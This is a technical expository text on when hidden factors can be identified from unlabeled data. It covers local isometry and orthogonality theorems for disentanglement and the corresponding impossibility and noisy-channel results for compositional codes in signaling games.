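If the factors are uniform, local isometry rules out the alternative factors. Suppose the observation is the pair of numbers for position and brightness. When the alternative factors are at (0.50, 0.50), small steps in them still move the observation by the distance local isometry requires. At (0.84, 0.50), a small step in the first factor moves the observation 1.22 times that distance, and a small step in the second moves it only 0.84 times that distance. This happens because converting from uniform to Gaussian and back stretches some regions and squeezes others.

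Local isometry also excludes every other nonlinear alternative, because of a property called rigidity. If a function's derivative is a rotation or reflection at every point of a connected region, the whole function is one fixed rotation or reflection plus a shift. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares this to a solid body that can be turned and moved but not deformed. Two locally isometric descriptions of the same pictures can therefore differ only by a rigid motion, and linear ICA can undo the rotation when the factors are non-Gaussian.

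Horan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method by combining two older algorithms. Hessian eigenmaps, which Donoho and Grimes published in 2003, first finds each picture's nearest neighbors and fits a flat patch to each neighborhood. From these patches it builds a matrix that measures how strongly a function curves along the surface formed by the pictures. With $d$ factors and a locally isometric process, the only functions that do not curve are constants and linear functions of the factors. The algorithm takes the $d+1$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and discards the constant one. The remaining $d$ eigenvectors give the factors up to a linear transformation. FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, then undoes that transformation.

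The proof combines the existing guarantees for the two algorithms. It assumes infinitely many samples and factors whose possible values form a connected region. The process doesn't have to be locally isometric in the factors as recorded. For example, it would not be locally isometric in the logarithm of a square's horizontal position. The theorem still applies if some rescaling of each factor, followed if necessary by a linear mixing, gives a locally isometric description. The non-Gaussianity requirement then applies to the rescaled factors.

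### Horan's image experiments

Donoho and Grimes had shown that a white square moving across a black background meets the condition. Given 3,000 pictures of the square, Hessian eigenmaps found a linear mixture of its horizontal and vertical position, and fastICA separated the two.

For more realistic pictures, Horan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a network that generates photograph-like images from an internal code. They chose two directions in this code that visibly controlled different properties, such as a cat's pose and fur color or the viewpoint and color of a car. They generated 3,000 images with independent, uniformly distributed settings of the two properties, and held fixed the other directions they had found. They built eight such collections, including faces, horses, kitchens and churches.

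They compared the results with the true settings using the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each learned coordinate with one factor and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. On one of the cat collections their method scored 0.97, while an autoencoder designed to favor simple codes scored 0.39. The method found the factors in all eight collections. The ordinary autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis, a linear method. Computing the coordinates took about seven seconds per collection, compared with more than an hour to train an autoencoder.

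The comparison with autoencoders is limited, since Horan and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good settings, and their VAE apparently did not use its code at all. But they also trained an autoencoder of the same design to reproduce the coordinates that their own method had found, and it learned them almost perfectly. The network could therefore represent the factors, but ordinary training was not enough to make it do so.

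The experiments' implications for photographs are less clear. Horan and colleagues chose uniform settings, so one of the two assumptions held by design. StyleGAN2's standard training may also have favored the other, local isometry, because it includes a penalty that pushes equal steps in the model's internal code toward equal changes in the image. Even so, local isometry held only approximately. For nearby pairs of cat images, the correlation between distance in the learned coordinates and distance in pixels was 0.68, compared with 0.12 for the autoencoder.

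The sampling was also very dense, as Horan and colleagues acknowledge. Three thousand pictures of a two-factor process give roughly 55 settings per factor. The same density with six factors would require 27 billion pictures. Methods of this kind can give wrong results when samples are sparse, and applying them to millions of images may require special approximations.

### From equal steps to right angles

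Many ordinary processes are not locally isometric. Moving a large square by one pixel changes more of the picture than moving a small square by one pixel. If size and position are both factors, rescaling each separately cannot make all steps change the picture equally. Even so, growing the square and moving it change the picture in perpendicular directions, because growth adds light on both sides while movement adds it on one side and removes it on the other.

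Buchholz and colleagues studied how far the condition can be weakened. Each diagonal entry of $J^{T}J$ is the squared length of the change that one factor produces, and the off-diagonal entries are zero when those changes are at right angles to each other.

| Type of process | Condition | Are independent factors recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| locally isometric | $J^{T}J = I$ | yes, with at most one Gaussian factor |
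| angle-preserving | $J^{T}J = \lambda^2 I$, where $\lambda$ may vary from place to place | yes, with at most one Gaussian factor and mild further conditions |
| orthogonal | $J^{T}J$ is diagonal | only a local guarantee in 2022 |
| volume-preserving | $\lvert J\rvert = 1$ | no |

The orthogonal processes are the ones that satisfy the criterion of Gresele and colleagues, who call their approach independent mechanism analysis. They had shown that the criterion rejects several well-known kinds of rival. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) points out that this result is a necessary step toward a recovery theorem but does not establish one, since other rivals might remain.

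Buchholz and colleagues proved a partial result: no gradual deformation can turn an orthogonal process into a rival while preserving the right angles, the distribution of observations and the process's behavior near the edges of the factors' range. Unrestricted processes, by contrast, allow uncountably many such deformations. The result does not rule out a rival that no gradual deformation can reach.

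Buchholz and colleagues also found cases that any full theorem for orthogonal processes has to exclude. Suppose the factors are uniform, but the process stretches each one separately until the observations form a round Gaussian cloud. This process is orthogonal, and it stays orthogonal if it also rotates the cloud, which it can do without changing the cloud's distribution. Requiring non-Gaussian factors is therefore no longer enough, because the process itself can make them Gaussian. The same problem arises with any smooth, perfectly round cloud of observations. They considered these cases exceptional and conjectured that the factors of a typical orthogonal process can be recovered.

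### A ball on a field

The orthogonality condition alone does not determine the factors. For example, the position of a ball on a field can be given by its distances $x$ along the field and $y$ across it, or by its polar coordinates, which are its distance $r$ and direction $\theta$ from a fixed point. In polar coordinates, the ball is at $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$. Increasing $r$ moves it in the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and increasing $\theta$ moves it in the direction $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. These directions are perpendicular everywhere, as are those of $x$ and $y$, so both descriptions satisfy the condition.

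If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, independence can distinguish $x$ and $y$ from distance and direction, because $x$ and $y$ are independent while distance and direction are not. But real factors are often dependent, and once dependence is allowed, independence can no longer be used to choose between the two descriptions. Even the raw observations could then be treated as the factors, because a process that copies its inputs is orthogonal and can produce any data, given a suitable distribution of inputs.

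A theorem from 2026 replaces independence with the condition that every combination of factor values is possible, though not necessarily equally common. This condition can still hold when two factors are dependent, for example when one is 0 in 90 percent of the cases where the other is 0, because its other values occur in the remaining 10 percent.

On a field 100 meters long and 60 meters wide, the ball can be 40 meters from the center along the length of the field but not across it, because the touchline is only 30 meters away. Some combinations of distance and direction are therefore impossible. But every $x$ between the two ends can occur with every $y$ between the two sides, so the condition selects $x$ and $y$ rather than distance and direction.

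A fan-shaped field, like a baseball outfield, could cover distances of 50 to 100 meters from home plate and directions of 0 to 90 degrees. Every distance can occur with every direction. But if the ball is at $x = 90$, $y$ can be at most about 44 meters, whereas at $x = 10$ it can be almost 100. The condition therefore selects distance and direction here. The factors the theorem recovers thus depend on the shape of the field, even though the ball moves in the same plane and looks the same in both cases.

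Without the right angles, the condition on combinations would not be enough to recover the factors. Wang and Jordan claimed in 2021 that factors can be recovered from unlabeled data if their ranges are bounded and all combinations of their values are possible. Ghosh and colleagues gave a counterexample on a square whose sides run from −1 to 1. They left every point more than 0.9 from the center in place and rotated the others around the center by an angle that depends on their distance from it. With their settings, the point (0.5, 0) moves to about (0.07, −0.50). The new coordinates still fill the square, and they are uniform and independent if the old ones were, but they mix the old factors.

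The orthogonality assumption rules out the whirlpool. If the observation is the original pair of coordinates and the twisted coordinates are at (0.5, 0), small steps in each twisted coordinate move the observation in directions about 151 degrees apart, whereas orthogonality requires 90. Wang and Jordan revised their theorem in response.

### The 2026 orthogonality theorem

The theorem requires both that the factors push the observation in perpendicular directions at every setting and that their range be bounded and become a box after a separate rescaling of each factor. The process also has to be smooth enough that its behavior around one point determines its behavior everywhere, and it has to remain invertible up to the edges of the range. This last requirement excludes the process that stretches uniform factors into a Gaussian cloud, because the stretching becomes infinite at the edges.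 When all the conditions hold, unlimited data determine the factors up to order and rescaling, even if the factors are dependent.

The proof starts with two sets of factors that both satisfy the conditions and produce the same observations. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the function that turns one set into the other. Because both sets have perpendicular effects at each point, the derivative of $\mathbf{h}$ has the form

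$$J_{\mathbf{h}} = D_1^{-1} R\, D_2,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ only stretch individual axes and $R$ is a rotation or reflection. All the mixing is in $R$, so the task is to show that $R$ does no more than reorder and flip axes.

After rescaling, $\mathbf{h}$ is a smooth, invertible map from one cube onto another, so it takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Moving along a face of one cube means moving along the corresponding face of the other, so $R$ cannot mix the direction perpendicular to the face with the directions along it. Several faces meet at each edge, and together they restrict $R$ to reordering and flipping axes there. $R$ also cannot change along an edge, because it would have to jump from one arrangement to another.

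The theorem extends this result from the edges to the interior by using a further assumption about higher derivatives. Roughly, how the relation between the two sets changes when each factor varies alone determines how it changes when several vary together. At a corner, $R$ does not change when any single factor varies, so by this assumption it does not change when several do. Since everything is very smooth, $R$ is then the same throughout the cube.

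This extra assumption is less intuitive than the right angles. It restricts how two candidate descriptions relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues criticized Wang and Jordan's revised theorem for using a condition of this general kind, because it was unclear what the condition meant for the data-generating process or whether anyone could test it. The 2026 paper anticipates such concerns, arguing that its condition applies to every process in the permitted class and so really restricts each process separately. The motivating idea is that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would belong to none of them. This idea gives the condition a meaning, but there is still no obvious way to test it.

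The team tested the theorem on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, some independent and some strongly dependent. It trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that assign an exact probability to each observation, and gave half of them an added penalty for departures from right angles. Gresele and colleagues had introduced this penalty and found it helpful with five and seven sources. The team trained 30 models for each combination of settings, 720 in all.

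The models fitted the data about equally well with and without the penalty, but they found different factors. The results below are for six independent factors.

| Model | Mean correlation coefficient | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| VAE with a stronger penalty on total correlation | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The penalty worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The VAEs, which have a built-in tendency toward perpendicular directions, had results between those of the two kinds of flow.

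Recovery was worse with nine factors. Training sometimes got stuck in solutions where the learned range had folded over on itself, and the remedy, an extra penalty near the edges, requires some prior knowledge of the range. Computing the right-angle penalty also requires the full matrix of derivatives at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. The artificial processes were all built to have perpendicular effects, so the experiments show that training can exploit the condition when it holds, but not how often it holds.

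### Do the positive theorems refute the 2019 result?

The team presents its theorem as a challenge to the prevailing claims that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But Horan and colleagues, whose theorem has the same general form, wrote that their work does not contradict the impossibility theorems and that they "agree with the fundamental need for inductive biases".

Horan and colleagues are right about the logic, because the 2019 theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, whereas the positive theorems concern models that meet certain conditions. In the disc example, a learner that requires perpendicular effects selects position and brightness whichever of the two programs made the pictures. If the program with the alternative pair made them, the learner is wrong, as the 2019 theorem predicts. The 2026 theorem avoids this failure only by assuming that such programs never produce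 the data.

That assumption and the learner's preference for perpendicular effects together supply the biases on both method and data that Locatello and colleagues called for. Kuciński and colleagues also give both an impossibility argument for messages and a positive theorem that relies on a noisy channel. The two are consistent for the same reason.

The team could answer that it isn't making an assumption about the data, because it proposes to treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a factor, not as a property to verify in each dataset. Under that definition, the two numbers in the alternative pair aren't factors, so they aren't a competing set. This position is coherent, and the ball on the field shows its appeal, since it replaces a vague question about the true coordinates with a precise one. But a definition can't guarantee that the numbers it selects are the properties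 people had in mind. For example, someone who wants distance and direction on a rectangular field will get $x$ and $y$.

The positive theorems refute some stronger claims that are easily confused with the 2019 result. Khemakhem and colleagues wrote that "models with any form of unconditional prior p(z) are unidentifiable," meaning models that use no auxiliary variable. This is true if the process that turns factors into observations is unrestricted, but Horan's theorem shows that it fails for locally isometric processes with non-Gaussian factors. The 2026 theorem also shows that the factors need not be independent. So neither labels nor independence is necessary if something else constrains the process.

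### Checking the assumptions on real data

How useful each theorem is in practice depends on whether anyone can tell that its conditions hold. For labels and time stamps, part of the check is easy. If the pictures have the same distribution under every label, the label carries no useful information. It is harder to establish that the hidden factors are independent within each label, because nobody observes the factors. For pairs, the evidence comes mainly from how the pairs were made. A photographer who moves only one object between two shots has good reason to believe that only its position changed, though its shadow will have moved too.

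Researchers can partly test local isometry without knowing the factors. Horan and colleagues scored how well their learned coordinates preserved distances between nearby pictures, and used the score to choose the number of neighbors for their algorithm. A low score suggests a problem, but a high score doesn't show that the desired factors also preserve distances. Horan and colleagues cite a mathematical result that any smooth surface of pictures can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one with a locally isometric description. They acknowledge that this description must also match the desired factors up to rescaling and linear mixing, and to check that they needed images whose factors they already knew.

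The right-angle condition can fail for ordinary factors such as length and brightness. If a bright horizontal bar on a black background covers nine pixels fully and half of a tenth, lengthening it slightly adds light only to the half-covered pixel, while making it brighter adds light to all ten. The two changes overlap in the half-covered pixel, and the angle between them is about 81 degrees. For a bar that covers two and a half pixels, the angle is about 71 degrees. Length and brightness therefore satisfy the condition only approximately, and less well for small objects.

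An approximate fit may still be useful. Gresele and colleagues built artificial processes from random networks with two, three or four layers and measured how far each departed from right angles. The departures grew with the number of layers, but Darmois's rival solutions usually departed further. A learner that minimizes the departure might therefore select the true factors over that kind of rival. There is no comparable guarantee against all rivals, and Buchholz and colleagues left processes that only nearly satisfy such conditions to future work.

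Even when all combinations of factors are possible, as the condition requires, a dataset may not include them all. Altitude and temperature are correlated, and although a heated room on a mountain can be warm at high altitude, a dataset of outdoor weather readings might contain no such case. The 2026 team says that its condition concerns what the underlying process can produce, not what a finite dataset includes. But a learner has only the dataset, and if two properties never vary separately in it, nothing in the data shows that they are separate. More broadly, Cunningham is concerned that rigid constraints on the process may be wrong for real data, and proposes studying factors locally, around one data point at a time, without assuming a single invertible process for the whole dataset.

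With a simulator or a robot arm, one can test the right-angle assumption directly by varying one factor at a time and measuring how the picture changes. But anyone who can do this can also produce pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor, and a learner given such pairs no longer needs the assumption.

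## The same argument for discrete messages

The 2019 proof stretches and reflects continuous factors, but signaling games use discrete symbols and discrete features, such as color and shape. Kuciński and colleagues therefore replaced the reflection with a reshuffling of the objects, which gave them a one-line proof.

### Reshuffling equally likely objects

Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every combination of feature values, such as the four objects made from two colors and two shapes. A permutation $\pi$ sends each combination to exactly one combination, possibly itself. According to Theorem 1 of Kuciński and colleagues, if $\mu$ is the uniform distribution on $\mathcal{F}$, then the distribution after the reshuffling, $\mu \circ \pi^{-1}$, is also uniform. The reason is that every combination $f$ has the probability

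$$(\mu \circ \pi^{-1})(f) = \mu\big(\pi^{-1}(f)\big) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

For example, suppose each of the four objects appears a quarter of the time. Replacing every red circle with a green circle and every green circle with a red one leaves these frequencies unchanged.

The consequences for learning are the same as with the disc. An object has the property *match* if it is a red square or a green circle. One program flips a coin for color and a coin for shape, then draws the object. Another flips a coin for shape and a coin for match, computes the color from the two (a circle with match is green, a circle without it is red), then draws the object with the same drawing code. Both programs produce the same pictures equally often, so no collection of pictures can show whether the hidden features included color or match.

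Of the 24 two-letter codes, the 16 that are not compositional for color and shape also use match for one of their symbols. Each symbol has two possible letters, so it divides the objects into two groups. These groups must be pairs, because if three objects shared a first letter, the second letter could not tell all three apart. The objects can be paired only by color, by shape or by match. The two symbols must also pair them differently, or some objects would share a message.

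| What the two symbols stand for | Example: red square, red circle, green square, green circle | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|
| color and shape | aa, ba, ab, bb | 8 |
| shape and match | aa, bb, ab, ba | 8 |
| color and match | aa, ab, bb, ba | 8 |

Each row has eight codes because the two features can come in either order and, in each position, the letters can be matched to the feature's values in two ways. Each of the 24 codes is therefore compositional for exactly one pair of features. Calling 16 of them non-compositional assumes that color and shape are the features that count.

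The same holds in larger worlds with exactly as many messages as objects. Any one-to-one code, however jumbled it looks, is compositional if we define the first feature as whatever the first symbol distinguishes, the second feature as whatever the second symbol distinguishes, and so on. No person might think of naming these features. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that we can expect a learning process to reach compositionality only with prior assumptions about both the data and the learning framework. Locatello and colleagues drew the same conclusion about disentanglement for images.

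### What carries over from the continuous theorem

Kuciński and colleagues describe their theorem as a discrete version of the 2019 one. The two differ in how much mixing they guarantee and how much they assume about the distribution.

Theorem 1 alone does not guarantee any mixing. For example, one permutation it permits swaps red and green, which only renames the colors. Of the 24 permutations of the four objects, 8 only rename or reorder color and shape, and the other 16 make match one of the new attributes. In the 2019 theorem, by contrast, every new factor depends on every old one.

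Complete entanglement is impossible with two colors and two shapes. Match is the only two-and-two division that depends on both color and shape, and a rival set needs two different divisions, so at least one must be color or shape. Complete entanglement becomes possible with three colors and three shapes. We can number the colors 0, 1 and 2, and the shapes likewise. The first new feature is the remainder when the color number plus the shape number is divided by 3, and the second is the remainder when the color number plus twice the shape number is divided by 3. The nine objects get nine different pairs of new values, and changing only the color or only the shape always changes both new features.

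The assumption of a uniform distribution matters more here than in the continuous case. The 2019 proof covers factors with any continuous distribution, because replacing each value with its percentile makes the distribution uniform. This doesn't work for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, because relabeling its two outcomes can't make them equally likely.

Unequal frequencies can therefore reveal the features. Suppose 70 percent of objects are red and, independently, 60 percent are square. Red squares then make up 42 percent of objects and green circles 12 percent, so 54 percent have match. If shape and match were independent, squares with match would make up 0.60 × 0.54, or about 32 percent. But these are the red squares, which make up 42 percent. So a learner that looks for independent features can reject the pair shape and match, and the pair color and match in the same way.

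*Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) proved a general theorem of this kind for discrete sources mixed by addition, with totals wrapping around at a prime number as in the example with three colors. Unlimited data determine the sources, up to order and relabeling, if and only if none of them is uniform. The proof uses the fact that adding independent sources tends to make the result more uniform. Match is such a mixture, since it depends on whether the color number and the shape number add up to an even total. In the example, match has an entropy of 0.995 bits, compared with 0.88 for color and 0.97 for shape, so the learner can find the true features by choosing the divisions with the lowest entropy.

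Yeredor compares the uniform distribution here to the Gaussian in ordinary ICA, but ordinary ICA still works with one Gaussian source, while the discrete version fails if even one source is uniform, such as a balanced two-valued feature. If half the objects are red and half green, and 60 percent are square and the rest circles, independently of color, then red circles and green circles each make up 20 percent. Swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged, so shape and match are as independent as shape and color.

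This way out has limits. Yeredor's theorem covers every possible rival when there are four objects, but in larger worlds most permutations are not sums of the original features, so the theorem does not cover them. When features are nearly balanced, the frequencies differ only slightly, and detecting the difference takes many observations. The learner must also prefer independent features, and the true features must be independent, so the method and the data each still need a bias. Finally, experimenters often balance their data on purpose. For example, one of the image sets that Kuciński and colleagues used has exactly 1,000 pictures of each combination of color and shape.

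### A channel that garbles symbols

Their second theorem gives conditions under which compositional codes are the best ones. It adds a noisy channel between the sender and the receiver. The channel treats each symbol of the message independently, passing it on unchanged with probability $1-e$ and otherwise replacing it with one of the other symbols, chosen at random.

The theorem makes several further assumptions. The objects have $K$ features, with $K$ at least 2, and every feature has the same number of values, $n$. The alphabet has $n$ symbols and a message has $K$ of them, so there are exactly as many messages as objects. The sender sees the features themselves, not a picture from which it would have to extract them. The code is one-to-one, and the receiver knows it perfectly: on receiving a message, it picks the object to which that message belongs. The agents try to minimize

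$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\rho(f', f))\big],$$

where $f$ is the true object, $f'$ is the object the receiver picks, and $\rho$ counts the features in which they differ. $H$ can be any function that increases with every additional mistake. Finally, $e$ has to be below $(n-1)/n$. At that level of noise every symbol is equally likely to arrive, whichever one the sender chose, so the channel carries no information. For two letters the threshold is 0.5, and for five it is 0.8.

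Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 shows that the one-to-one codes with the lowest loss are exactly those that are compositional for the listed features.

The four objects show why. Suppose the loss is the number of features, color and shape, that the receiver gets wrong, and the sender sees a red square and sends *aa*. With the code *aa*, *ba*, *ab*, *bb*, each garbled symbol makes one feature wrong. With the code for shape and match, *aa*, *bb*, *ab*, *ba*, a garbled first symbol turns the message into *ba*, so the receiver picks the green circle and gets both features wrong.

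| What the channel garbles | Probability at e = 0.1 | Features wrong, color-and-shape code | Features wrong, shape-and-match code |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| first symbol only | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| second symbol only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| both symbols | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |

On average, the color-and-shape code gets $2e$ features wrong. The shape-and-match code gets

$$2e(1-e) + e(1-e) + e^2 = 3e - 2e^2$$

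wrong. At $e = 0.1$ that is 0.20 against 0.28. The extra mistakes all concern color, which the receiver has to work out from both symbols and so gets wrong 18 percent of the time, while it gets shape wrong 10 percent of the time. The codes for color and match also score 0.28, with shape as the weak point. The difference between the two formulas is $e(1-2e)$, which is largest at $e = 0.25$ and disappears at $e = 0.5$, the theorem's threshold. Above 0.5 the color-and-shape code is the worse of the two.

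### The swap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 2 shows how to improve any code that breaks the correspondence between features and symbols. Fix one object $f_0$ with message $s_0$. A particular message that differs from $s_0$ in $d$ symbols arrives with probability

$$(1-e)^{K-d}\left(\frac{e}{n-1}\right)^{d}.$$

Below the noise threshold, this probability shrinks as $d$ grows, so the receiver is more likely to get a slightly garbled message than a badly garbled one. A good code should therefore assign the messages closest to $s_0$ to the objects most like $f_0$.

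Suppose that a code does not do this, and take the largest distance $k$ at which objects and messages fail to correspond. Some object $f_1$ then differs from $f_0$ in $k$ features, although its message $s_1$ differs from $s_0$ in fewer than $k$ symbols. Because there are as many messages as objects at each distance, there is also some message $s_2$ that differs from $s_0$ in $k$ symbols, although its object $f_2$ differs from $f_0$ in fewer than $k$ features. Now swap the two messages, so that $f_1$ gets $s_2$ and $f_2$ gets $s_1$. The loss for $f_0$ changes by

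$$\big[H(\rho(f_0,f_1)) - H(\rho(f_0,f_2))\big]\,\big[P(s_2|s_0) - P(s_1|s_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is positive because confusing $f_0$ with $f_1$ is the worse mistake. The second is negative because $s_2$ is the rarer message. The product is negative, so the swap lowers the loss.

In the shape-and-match code, let $f_0$ be the red square, with the message *aa*. The green circle differs from it in both features, but its message, *ba*, is only one symbol away. The message *bb* is two symbols away but belongs to the red circle, which differs only in shape. Giving *bb* to the green circle and *ba* to the red circle produces the color-and-shape code and reduces the average number of wrong features for the red square from 0.28 to 0.20.

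A swap that helps one object might hurt others, so the proof also bounds the loss for each object separately. No code can bring this loss below $\mathbb{E}[H(B)]$, where $B$ is the number of symbols the channel garbles. A compositional code reaches this minimum for every object, because each garbled symbol causes exactly one wrong feature. In larger worlds, some other codes also reach it for one object, but none does so for all of them. Compositional codes therefore have the lowest average loss, provided every object can occur.

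### Partial credit for chosen features

Theorem 2 doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because Theorem 2's loss function already contains the list of features. If the agents instead succeed only when the receiver picks exactly the right object, all 24 codes do equally well. With each code, both symbols arrive intact and the receiver picks correctly with probability $(1-e)^2$, which is 81 percent at $e = 0.1$. The first bracket in the swap formula becomes zero, because getting two features wrong now incurs the same loss as getting one wrong.

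The noise is also necessary. Without it, the receiver never makes a mistake with any one-to-one code, so the agents never earn partial credit and all 24 codes again score the same.

But only the partial credit distinguishes color and shape from other features. The channel garbles every symbol at the same rate, whatever it stands for. If the experimenter gave credit for shape and match instead, the shape-and-match codes would average 0.20 mistakes and the color-and-shape codes 0.28. Noise therefore favors codes for whichever features are rewarded. Consistent with this, the agents that Kuciński and colleagues trained on shuffled color-and-shape labels developed codes for the shuffled features.

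Theorem 2 is still informative because it identifies a mechanism that turns a preference about mistakes into a preference about codes. In a noiseless game, rewarding an agent for each correct feature is not enough to make it use one symbol per feature, because a code for shape and match earns the same reward. The theorem does not explain how agents could discover the features for themselves.

### Nowak and Krakauer, and error-correcting codes

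Kuciński and colleagues credit the idea that noise drives the development of language to Nowak and Krakauer. In 1999, Nowak and Krakauer showed that compositionality at the level of words is the best way to communicate in a noisy environment, under a particular measure of evolutionary fitness.

In *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, Plotkin and Nowak (2001) describe a related model in which individuals who communicate better have more offspring. The payoff is the expected number of objects that a listener identifies correctly. If every object has its own sound, confusion between similar sounds limits the payoff. For example, suppose the sounds lie on a line from 0 to 1 and their similarity falls with distance $d$ as $\exp(-\alpha d)$. The payoff then never exceeds $1 + \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 10$, listeners correctly identify at most six objects on average, however many sounds the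 language has.

Stringing sounds together into words removes this limit. Plotkin and Nowak derive this from Claude Shannon's 1948 noisy-channel theorem, which implies that as words get longer, their number can grow exponentially while the probability of misunderstanding one falls exponentially.

This explains why signals would have parts, but not why the parts would have meanings. The payoff is all-or-nothing, so once a population has a set of words, it gains nothing by assigning similar words to similar objects. Shannon's proof uses randomly chosen words. Human languages are similar at the level of sounds, since the *r* in *red* doesn't stand for any part of the word's meaning.

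Nowak and Krakauer also asked when combining words into sentences is worthwhile. Stumpf, in *Language's place in nature*, summarizes their answer with lions and zebras that can each run or sleep. A language with one word for each event needs four words, and so does a language with grammar, which uses two nouns and two verbs but also requires speakers to remember each word's grammatical role. Grammar can help only when events outnumber nouns and verbs combined, as with three animals and three activities, where six words describe nine events. The advantage here comes from having less to remember, and it presupposes that events divide into animals and activities.

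Noise can even work against compositional codes. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that in a more general setting it might favor error-correcting codes, which add symbols to detect and repair damage. Their theorem avoids this possibility because its setting has no spare messages.

Suppose the agents have spare messages because they describe the four objects with five two-letter symbols instead of two, with $e$ still at 0.1. If every symbol stands for color or shape alone, the sender can do no better than repeat one feature three times and the other twice. The receiver takes a majority vote on the first feature and gets it wrong 2.8 percent of the time. It gets the other feature wrong 10 percent of the time, because it has to guess when the two copies disagree. Together, these errors average 0.128 wrong features per message.

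If the sender now gives color twice, shape twice and match once, any two messages differ in at least three symbols. The receiver can therefore correct any single error by picking the object whose message is closest to the one it received. The average falls to about 0.085. The reward still depends only on color and shape, but the better code includes a symbol for match.

### The game as a β-VAE

Outside Theorem 2, other parts of the training objective can also carry a bias, sometimes without the designer's knowledge. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, made this precise by writing the signaling game in the form of a β-VAE. With $S$ for the sender, $R$ for the receiver and $m$ for the message, the agents maximize

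$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S(m|x)}\big[\log R(x|m)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(m|x)\,\|\,P(m)\big)\Big],$$

where $P(m)$ is a prior distribution over messages.

The usual objective has only the first term and no explicit prior. Ueda and Taniguchi showed that it has an implicit prior under which all messages are equally likely. The term for this prior is the same constant for every message, so including it doesn't change the direction of training.

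A uniform prior favors long messages when messages vary in length. With eight letters and an end-of-message marker, there are eight times as many five-letter messages as four-letter ones, so if all messages are equally likely, the longest lengths are by far the most common. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that this helps explain why agents in a 2019 study by Chaabouni and colleagues gave longer messages to more frequent objects, whereas frequent words in human languages tend to be short. They add this to earlier explanations based on the agents' inductive biases, such as the absence of any pressure on the sender to be lazy.

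In Ueda and Taniguchi's version, the receiver contains a small language model that learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it, and its predictions serve as the prior. An unpredictable message now incurs a larger penalty. They tested this on sets of 4,096 objects, which ranged from two attributes with 64 values each to twelve attributes with two values each. Messages could have up to 32 symbols, and they ran each setting with 16 different random seeds. They divided the messages into segments wherever the next symbol became harder to predict, just as the next letter does at the end of an English word.

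With the learned prior, messages had more segments when the objects had more attributes, and the language had more distinct segments when the attributes had more values. Both patterns would be expected if segments stood for attribute values, and neither appeared with the usual objective or with a fixed prior that favored short messages. Topographic similarity also rose with the learned prior. However, if the segments behaved fully like words, topographic similarity would be higher when comparing whole segments than when comparing single symbols, since the word *apple* relates to apples in a way that its letters don't. It was lower under all three objectives.

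Ueda and Taniguchi tentatively explain the result by two opposing pressures. One favors symbols the receiver can predict, and the other favors an unpredictable symbol about once per attribute, which the receiver needs to reconstruct several independent attributes. Theorem 1 shows that this explanation is incomplete. If the 4,096 objects are equally common, reshuffling them doesn't change the value of the objective, because when the sender and receiver both adopt the reshuffled code, the receiver reconstructs the objects equally well from the same messages. Even the number of attributes depends on how the objects are described, since twelve two-valued attributes can be grouped into two attributes with 64 values each. The objective alone therefore cannot explain why the number of segments followed the experimenters' list of attributes. The information about that list presumably came from the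 networks, which receive each object as a list of attribute values.

### Whether the receiver understands the parts

So far, compositionality has meant a property of the code, namely how messages change when objects change. Franke and LaCroix object that agents can use such a code without treating its parts as meaningful. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) sets out their argument with the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another signals the color, and a receiver has to name the outfit.

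In the standard model, the receiver learns by reinforcement. It has an urn for each pair of signals, and each urn contains balls labeled with outfits. On hearing *red* and *dress*, it draws a ball from the urn for that pair and names the outfit on it. If the answer is right, it adds another ball with that label to the urn. Over many rounds, most of the balls in each urn come to have the right label, and each pair of signals comes to carry 2 bits, enough to identify one of four outfits.

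Now suppose the second sender forgets the word *red* and says *rouge* instead. Someone who understood the parts would still know from *dress* that the professor is wearing a dress. But the receiver has never encountered *dress* with *rouge*, so it guesses among all four outfits. Since half of all messages now contain *rouge*, the average information falls from 2 bits to 1. If the receiver had kept its knowledge of the garments, the average would have fallen only to 1.5. LaCroix concluded that work on the evolution of compositionality may be wrong to focus on syntax alone.

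The objection applies to the receiver in Theorem 2, which looks up whole messages in a table. A compositional code limits the receiver's error because the channel replaces one symbol with another that the code already uses, so the altered message is always in the table and refers to a similar object. The receiver does not need to know what any single symbol means. The theorem therefore shows that the code is robust, but does not establish whether its users could interpret part of a message.

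Freeborn accepts the objection to the standard model but argues that a different receiver solves the problem. The "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each single signal: *red*, *blue*, *dress* and *suit*. When it correctly names a red dress, it adds a ball with that label to both the *red* urn and the *dress* urn. If it simply pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would be right only half the time, because the *red* urn also contains red suits and the *dress* urn blue dresses. It therefore needs a rule that exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. Freeborn uses the softmax function, which gives an answer with share $x_j$ the probability

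$$\frac{\exp(x_j/T)}{\sum_i \exp(x_i/T)}.$$

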